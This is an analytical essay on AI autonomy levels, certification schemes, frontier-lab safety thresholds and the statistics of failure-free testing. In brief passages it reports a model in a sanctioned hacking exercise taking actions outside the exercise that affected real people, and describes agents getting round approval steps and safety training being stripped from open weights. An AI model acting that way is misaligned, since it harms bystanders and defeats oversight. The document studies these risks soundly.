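Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use levels to decide who may access an AI system. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system for learning, even anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its users would have to register and identify themselves as the systems become more capable. Only organizations that had passed a vetting process could use Tier 3, the most capable systems.

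Toh and Jain rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings sets the tier:

tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, consequence tier, usage and safety tier)

A system that never acts without a prompt could still be in Tier 3 because it can help design dangerous biological agents. A high autonomy rating also moves a system towards Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

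This scheme requires more safety evidence than the other two. The developer would have to show that the system has passed tests for dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards survive attempts to remove them by further training. A system without this evidence would get the narrowest access in its tier, or go up a tier until the developer supplied the evidence. Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify each assignment.

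Toh and Jain do not give the cut-offs that a certifying body would need. Their mathematical summary includes a maximum risk that a regulator would set, but no way to estimate whether a system exceeds it. They do explain clearly why an assessment may not carry over to a modified system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can change them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. A tier certified for the original model would mean little for the modified copy.

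None of these schemes accepts a system on its autonomy level alone. The CSA's sketch comes closest, because it would reduce sign-offs and reviews for systems whose safety depends on human approval.

### How an autonomy certificate would work

In the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, the level itself is what an outside body certifies. The procedure for showing that an agent acts at its level "and no higher" has five steps:

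1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", which sets out what the agent must do to stay within the level, an argument and evidence that it does so, and the conditions in which the argument holds.
2. The developer sends this case to the outside body, along with access to a working agent that it has deployed privately for testing.
3. The body runs its own private tests to check the agent against the case.
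4. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate. If not, it asks for a new version of the agent, the case or both.
5. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

The outside body could be a government agency such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues think certificates would also help developers combine agents. In a group of only Level 1 agents, for example, every agent would be waiting for instructions.

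The developer would renew a certificate after a change to the agent or its environment by repeating the same steps with an updated agent and case. Even moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could require renewal, because there may be new tasks to divide between the agent and its user. The body could deal with minor updates faster, but it would need to be careful about what counts as minor. Giving the database agent a new model with the same four tools might look like a small change, but the new model could be much better at getting round the approval step.

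An autonomy case has the same structure as a safety case but supports a different claim. The database agent's developer might claim that the agent never deletes a record without an employee's approval. Testers could check this by trying to make it delete a record without approval. A safety case would also need to show how many wrong deletions the employee approves and how many wrong merges go through.

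### A test of ability for a claim about design

Feng and colleagues call their test for assigning a level an "assisted evaluation". The agent tries a set of tasks alone, then gets more help in each round until it passes. The helper, either a person or another AI agent, logs this help, and the testers use the log to assign the level.

An agent could need five rounds of testing to reach Level 1. To save time, the testers can start the agent at the level they expect, then give it less help if it passes and more if it fails.

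The least help an agent needs depends on its capability, but Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice and argue against using capability tests alone to measure it. The agent's level also depends on the pass mark. The agent that corrects 85 per cent of postcodes alone might be at Level 3 with a pass mark of 95 per cent, but with the same design it would be at Level 5 with a pass mark of 80 per cent. A stricter test can therefore give the agent a lower level, and anyone who thinks low autonomy means safety would conclude that the agent is safer.

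This would be especially misleading on a certificate. The postcode agent could hold a certificate for Level 3 "and no higher" yet still work without waiting for anyone's help.

To support "no higher", testers would have to check what the agent does when it should wait. They could have the user ignore or refuse its requests and count how often it goes ahead anyway. If the database agent made no unapproved deletions in 1,000 such trials, the testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.3 per cent in similar, independent cases.

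The proposal doesn't rule out such tests, since the outside body checks whatever claims are in the autonomy case. Feng and colleagues describe their evaluation ideas as early. The two approaches also give the same result when software enforces the approval step. Working alone, the database agent would stop at its first deletion and fail. It would pass once someone approved its deletions, so it would be rated Level 4, as designed.

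### What a buyer would infer from the word "certificate"

A buyer who sees "certified Level 4" on the database agent's packaging could correctly conclude that someone other than the vendor had tested the agent. But the buyer might not realize that the tests covered only whether the agent asks before it deletes a record.

Feng and colleagues compare their certificates to those websites use for encryption and authentication. The comparison fits, but it is not entirely reassuring, because a fraudulent shop can also have an encrypted website.

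*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes research from 1999 on WebTrust, a seal that certified an online shop's business and security practices. The seal led consumers to expect better products, although it did not cover product quality. Buyers could similarly expect accurate work from an AI agent whose autonomy certificate shows only that it asks permission.

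People's trust in a label may depend as much on who issued it as on its content. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect people's trust, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A certificate from a respected laboratory could therefore reassure many buyers, even if the laboratory had not tested what they were worried about.

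### Experiments on AI labels

No published experiment seems to have tested how people interpret an agent's autonomy level or a level of artificial general intelligence. The nearest studies concern labels meant to indicate how trustworthy an AI system is. Trusting a system more because of such a label is not a misreading, so these studies can only show how readily people rely on a label.

The study closest to this question, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), showed fictional smart fridges and voice assistants to 100 people in Germany and Austria. Some products had a label with a red, yellow or green light for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants trusted products with higher ratings more, were more willing to use them, and would pay more for them. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow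 light.

Participants knew that the label was meant to summarize seven European criteria for trustworthy AI. They did not know how Pfeuffer had combined the criteria or where the cut-offs were, and Pfeuffer had actually assigned the colours at random. People may rely on a graded label without knowing how a product earns its grade. But a traffic light, unlike "Level 4", makes it obvious which end of the scale is good. Each participant also saw all three colours, which may have made the differences more noticeable.

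Simple certification labels have had a similar effect in some studies. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). When participants learned that an AI system had a label, their trust in it rose from 49.4 to 58.5 out of 100 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses such as choosing music. The same people rated their trust before and after learning of the label, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

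In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, the first with 128 participants, and also found that a label increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. Listing the principles behind the label increased that intention further. Seeing a labeled system also reduced people's trust in unlabeled ones. If autonomy certificates had the same effect, a safe agent could lose customers because nobody had certified when it asks for approval.

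Tausch and colleagues found that quality assurances had almost no effect on people's trust in an AI financial adviser. They asked 520 people to imagine investing up to €100,000 with one of four advisers: a human, an AI system with no stated quality checks, an AI system with a certificate from TÜV (a German body well known for inspecting cars), or an AI system with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. Average trust in the AI adviser was 3.16 out of 5 with no stated checks, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

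Participants thought they understood the AI adviser with the proof better than the one with no stated checks. Hearing whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected their trust much more than any of the checks did. Drivers may likewise learn more from months of smooth journeys than from their car's autonomy level.

Some evidence suggests that people misunderstand what a label covers. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about a label's four categories. Eleven indicated that "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction". Some also worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

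In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" changed people's general impression of the AI, making it seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly affect their judgement of specific scenarios.

These studies do not show whether "Level 4" makes an agent seem safer or more dangerous, or whether buyers run fewer tests because of it. There also seems to be no well-documented case of a company, journalist or official citing an agent's level as proof that it was safe. The nearest examples include Reavis's remark about minimal risk at Level 0 and SAE International's promise of "increased safety and convenience" when it publicized its driving levels.

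An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give buyers the same description of the database agent with no label, with "Level 4", with "certified Level 4", or with "certified Level 4" and a warning that the label does not mean the agent is safe. They could ask each buyer how many trial deletions they would require and whether they would let the agent run overnight. If 50 per cent of buyers would skip the trial without a label and 60 per cent with one, the researchers would need about 390 buyers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

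### Disclaimers and sorting

Defenders of levels can reply that the designers of levels do not present them as proof of safety. Feng and colleagues distinguish an autonomy case from a safety case, and SAE International calls its levels descriptive. This is a fair defence of the designers, but the disclaimers protect buyers only if buyers see them and act differently as a result.

The evidence is mixed. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which may be why the certificate did not increase trust. No group saw the certificate without that statement, so the study cannot show whether the statement made a difference.

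*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the AI and how objective they thought it was, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and had only a limited effect on how far they followed its advice. A disclaimer beside an autonomy level might similarly change buyers' opinions more than their decisions, although a company choosing software may be more careful than a person chatting with an AI.

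The better defence of levels is that they help people sort cases. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that buyers often cannot check an AI system's quality themselves. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical figures might overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them. Levels can also help a company with 200 agents decide which to review first, and it can sensibly start with those that act alone. If it puts an agent too far back in the queue, it will find any problem later than it should, but if it exempts every low-level agent from review, it may never find the problem.

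A company can avoid this by treating a high level as a reason for more checks, but never treating a low level as a reason for fewer. The TrustX scheme mostly works this way, and it shows the rule's drawback. Of the seven kinds of agent that Liu and colleagues use as examples, four are in the high tier, three are in the medium tier and none are in the low tier. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is rated medium risk. A company with 200 agents might find that most of them belong in the high tier, and it would still have to decide which to test first.

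## Levels that trigger safeguards in AI companies' safety policies

TrustX's tiers are only advice, so a company can put an agent in the high tier and ignore the recommended controls without breaking a promise. Several AI developers have published levels that are meant to bind them. Each developer promises in advance to add certain safeguards if one of its models gains a certain dangerous ability. Because reaching such a level obliges the developer to act, a reader has better reason to associate it with safety than to associate a driving feature's level number with safety.

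### If-then commitments and biosafety levels

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Language models were then little more than chat programs, and Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) describes the rules as "if-then" commitments in its announcement of the policy's third version. For example, if a model became capable enough in biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

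The database company could likewise decide in advance that an agent able to bypass its settings may work only on a copy of the database. But the rule protects customers only if someone tests for the ability in time, the test detects it, the company admits the result, and working on a copy prevents the harm.

Anthropic loosely modelled its numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels, of which the United States has four. At Biosafety Level 1, people work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At Level 4, they wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola, in an isolated area with filtered air.

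A biosafety level describes the precautions a laboratory takes. Laboratories handle Ebola virus at Level 4 because it is deadly, and the precautions don't make the virus any less deadly. Biologists rate microbes on a separate scale of risk groups. The two numbers often match, but the right precautions also depend on the work. A laboratory may test blood samples for HIV at Level 2, while growing the virus in large amounts calls for Level 3. Neither number measures how often microbes escape. To find that out for Level 4 laboratories, we would need records of leaks and infected staff.

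### How the AI Safety Levels changed

In 2023, Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) could refer to either a model or the safeguards around it. Anthropic separated the two meanings in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "ASL" has since referred only to groups of safeguards, and a "capability threshold" is the level of ability that requires them.

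The same revision changed what some abilities triggered. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered higher safety standards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, and instead made it a "checkpoint" for further testing.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each ASL by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to a threshold in biology and far from one in AI research, so there may be no single next level.

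A level's requirements can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of theft. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models the same month.

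Until 2026, the policy also made a much broader promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is close to the definition of a safety assurance, although the policy does not quantify the acceptable level.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this wording. Anthropic kept the ASL label for safeguards it already uses, but stopped listing the controls that more capable models would need because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now describes what a developer should be able to argue. For instance, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become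 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make these arguments, but does not commit to following all of these recommendations alone.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives an example of such an argument. One of the eight claims behind its analysis of misaligned models is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is closer to a safety assurance than a list of controls is, because it is about the remaining risk. It is also harder to check than whether a company has installed a filter, which an outsider can find out, because experts may disagree about how strong an argument is, as Anthropic acknowledges. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was still the latest in early November.

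### What "under ASL-3" means

Suppose the vendor of the database agent advertises that it runs on a model "under ASL-3". A buyer might draw several conclusions from this.

| Possible conclusion | Does it follow from the label? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic applies a certain group of safeguards to the model | Yes. They include filters on conversations, access controls, searches for weaknesses and protection against theft |
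| The model can help someone make a biological weapon | Not necessarily. Anthropic has also applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell |
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | No. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee this, and the security standard leaves out sophisticated insiders |
| The model's own goals are harmless | No. ASL-3 is mainly about people who misuse or steal a model |
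| An outside body has approved the model | No. Anthropic decides which safeguards to apply |
| The agent rarely deletes the wrong record | No. The safeguards have nothing to do with customer records |

Readers can't use the label to rank models by safety either, because a higher ASL suggests both more dangerous capabilities and stronger safeguards. Suppose an older model with a lower ASL could help ten attackers a year to do serious harm, and its safeguards stop half of them. A newer model with a higher ASL could help 200, and its safeguards stop 95 per cent. Five attackers would succeed with the older model and ten with the newer one, so the newer model would be more dangerous despite its stronger safeguards.

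### High, Critical and critical capability levels

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first one, but their labels refer to different things. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A "High" model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" one could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

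The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. The framework sets separate levels for different dangers, such as misuse in cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research, so a model can reach some levels and not others.

Both companies therefore use their levels to describe what a model could do without safeguards, as biologists use risk groups to classify microbes. Anthropic uses ASLs to describe the safeguards, which makes them more like the biosafety levels of laboratories. Someone comparing an OpenAI model rated "High" with an Anthropic model "under ASL-3" would be comparing a model's capabilities with a set of safeguards. "High" is especially easy to misread as a verdict that the model is too dangerous to use, but OpenAI may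 release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

Even for the same ability, companies may set levels far apart. In OpenAI's framework, AI can reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress. A company whose research became three times as fast could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting this OpenAI test.

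### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

The developer runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and pays for the safeguards if it has. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic itself saw a problem with this and rewrote its policy partly for that reason. Under the old policy, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This could have misled people about the risk.

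Companies have the strongest incentive to conclude that a model has not crossed a level when that level requires the most demanding safeguards, which is also when being wrong would do the most harm. A company can reach this conclusion in good faith when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In the cases Anthropic describes, it applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty.

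Version 3.0 weakens the incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, but it does so by requiring Anthropic to do less when one has. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't put adequate safeguards in place, which they think makes it more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. It did not lower any safeguards already in use.

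It is debatable how firm the old promise was. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity on the day of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund write that many people appear to have read the commitment this way, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

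This is one of the clearer signs that people take a scheme of AI levels as a firmer assurance than it is. Nobody surveyed the readers, so we do not know how many read the policy this way. The reading was reasonable, because the promise was in the policy's opening sentence and the exception was in a footnote.

Williams and Freund were critical of version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports. They say it will "effectively be grading its own homework" until outside review becomes routine.

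### The automated-research threshold

It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic, for example, has defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in five different ways in less than two years. The worry behind this threshold is that AI could improve AI so quickly that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
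|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI that can dramatically speed up progress |
| February 2026 | AI that can fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic makes clear that progress in AI's abilities must double, not researchers' productivity |
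| July 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubled pace that is plausibly due to automation and likely to increase further |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on the policy's update page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of the two thresholds from 2025. It added that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a more distant one. A complete rewrite of the policy probably took longer than two weeks, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. But anyone following the announcements could no longer find out when its models crossed the old threshold.

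The April clarification makes a large difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra rounds this up to about ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be a long way from doubling its progress.

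The July version added a further condition, that the doubling must also be measured against the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and that AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 is 9, but the company is moving no faster than it used to, so under the July version it has not crossed the threshold. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company can rely on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

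#### An estimate of 1.97 and a limit of 2

METR, an independent evaluator, has examined Anthropic's conclusions about this threshold several times. In May 2026, it found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

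In its next public report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

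The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a fuller assessment, in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. With a range that wide, a company could defend saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not, so a policy that depends on the answer gives the company a good deal of discretion.

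The public cannot settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

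#### Crossing a threshold on expectations

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned investors on 2 November, in an amended filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a further amendment on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

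The policy allows this, because a doubled pace counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. That rule makes sense because test results describe research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will add its safeguards late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

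One day before the second amendment, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, because the pace of a company's research can now meet the threshold even if no particular model does. A buyer therefore could not learn from a model's label whether the company had met it. The policy requires Anthropic to have an outside reviewer examine a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but no model has.

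Crossing the threshold does not show that disaster is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an "early warning". An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still small, so the size of the risk can't be judged from whether the threshold has been crossed.

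Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, keeping detailed records of its AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. They do not include a pause, and the policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, for instance when it has clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The policy allows Anthropic to do this at any time, so the pause is not evidence that the threshold required it.

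### Safeguards built because of the levels

The argument for these levels is that they led companies to add safeguards. Anthropic credits its policy with making safeguards a requirement for launching a model while the company was growing fast and had other priorities. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons.

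Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with policies like Anthropic's, and these policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. By committing in advance, Anthropic gave employees and outsiders something to hold it to, though it might have built its classifiers, and governments might have passed similar laws, without numbered levels.

Definite rules also make failures visible. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Readers could learn of the late tests only because the policy had set a fixed interval of three months, whereas a requirement to make a "strong argument" sets no deadline.

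The goals that replaced some of the old commitments are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one of them early. It aimed to become as good at finding ways round its own biological and chemical safeguards as all the outsiders it pays through bug bounties to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had reached the goal, by comparing its automated system with the results of the bug bounties. It also plans to improve this kind of internal testing as one of its steps for the automated-research threshold, so that work was under way before it declared the threshold met.

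Anthropic's ASL-3 was a favourable case because one company could build the safeguards at a reasonable cost. RAND, a research organisation, considers the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". If a policy required that level of security, a company whose model crossed the threshold would have to stop work, break its promise or change the policy. Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose and rewrote the policy before reaching them.

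## What a safety assurance has to show

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks developers to argue that the risk left after their safeguards is low. Engineers who design shutdown systems for chemical plants have made this kind of argument for decades, and they express the results as numbered levels. Each level limits how often a system may fail dangerously, which makes these levels much closer to safety assurances than driving automation levels are, though people still misuse them.

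### Levels that limit failures

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions. A safety function is something equipment does to prevent a particular accident, such as closing a gas valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the function and compare that with the rate they can tolerate. The ratio between the two determines the SIL, and each step up requires ten times as much risk reduction.

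| SIL | Dangerous failures each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 3 function in continuous use may therefore fail dangerously no more than about once in 10 million hours, or 1,100 years.

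The database company needs far less than that. To meet its limit, its approvals must stop at least nine in ten wrong deletions, which is the bottom of SIL 1. An employee who catches 60 per cent of them misses 40 per cent, four times the maximum for even the lowest level. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic systems, so nobody would give the employee a SIL, but the comparison gives an idea of how weak a safeguard human approval can be.

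A high SIL does not mean that a plant is safe. Suppose a plant would have an explosion every year without its shutdown system, and a SIL 3 system cuts that to one every 5,000 years. A second plant, which has no shutdown system and therefore no SIL, would have one explosion every 20,000 years, a quarter as often as the first.

A SIL also doesn't belong to a component by itself. A supplier may sell "SIL 2 software", but whether a software fault is dangerous depends on the equipment around it. Redmill describes in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* how such confusion spread. More and more buyers expected suppliers to show that they used SILs, but the standards derived the levels in different ways and none explained them satisfactorily. Engineers often misunderstood the levels and applied them inconsistently.

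IEC 61508 recommends certain techniques for developing software at each SIL, and people treat use of those techniques as enough to claim the failure rate that the SIL implies. According to *SCSC Newsletter Software SILs*, there is no technical basis for linking the techniques to that failure rate, and any link could at best hold on average. An AI vendor would make the same mistake if it claimed a low error rate because its programmers had followed every recommended practice. Good practice may well reduce errors, but the vendor still needs evidence of how many remain.

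### Levels of scrutiny

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Evaluators examine a product more rigorously at higher levels. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentStripes*, a proposal for rating AI agents, that this rigour is independent of the security functions the manufacturer claims. A manufacturer could claim very few security functions for a product and still have a laboratory examine it at a high level.

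Windows 2000 shows that an EAL is not a grade for security. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for it in 2002. The requirements behind the certificate were written for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile, and they covered accidental and casual attempts to breach security, not determined attacks. In August 2003, the Blaster worm exploited a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP to spread across the internet. This did not make the certificate false, but a buyer who took EAL4 to mean "secure" would have been badly mistaken. Nobody seems to have surveyed buyers to find out how many made this mistake.

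### What failure-free runs can show

A SIL sets a target for the failure rate, and someone then has to show that the system meets it. The simplest evidence is a series of runs without a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

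(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is why 30,000 clean deletions supported the vendor's claim of fewer than one error in 10,000. The database agent makes about 400 deletions a day, so the company can calculate how long collecting the evidence from ordinary work would take.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence | Time at 400 deletions a day |
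|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 per cent | Under two hours |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 18 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | A week and a half-day |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 75 days |

These figures are upper limits. An agent with 300 clean runs may have a failure rate of zero, but the runs cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1 per cent.

For a system that works continuously, testers count hours instead of runs. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, they would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take a single system more than 3,400 years, or 1,000 copies almost three and a half years. Engineers therefore cannot rely on testing alone for the strictest targets.

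A single error in the trial raises the upper limit from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would need about 47,000 deletions instead of 30,000. The vendor could fix the fault and start again from zero, but it can't keep the earlier clean runs and drop the failure.

Small trials can easily miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the true rate was about 21 per cent, as these runs suggest, a tester would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such actions in five independent runs, and about a 10 per cent chance in ten. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the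 safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general release models, so the 21 per cent does not apply to ordinary customers.

### When the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, the trial resembles real use, and the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

An agent's errors may come in groups. Suppose the 30,000 trial deletions came from 200 nightly jobs of 150 deletions each, and that misreading the night's instructions would ruin the whole job. For such mistakes, the testers have only 200 independent observations. They can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of nights go wrong, but the company could lose 150 customers' records in one bad night. Running many copies of the agent would not help if every copy misread the same instruction.

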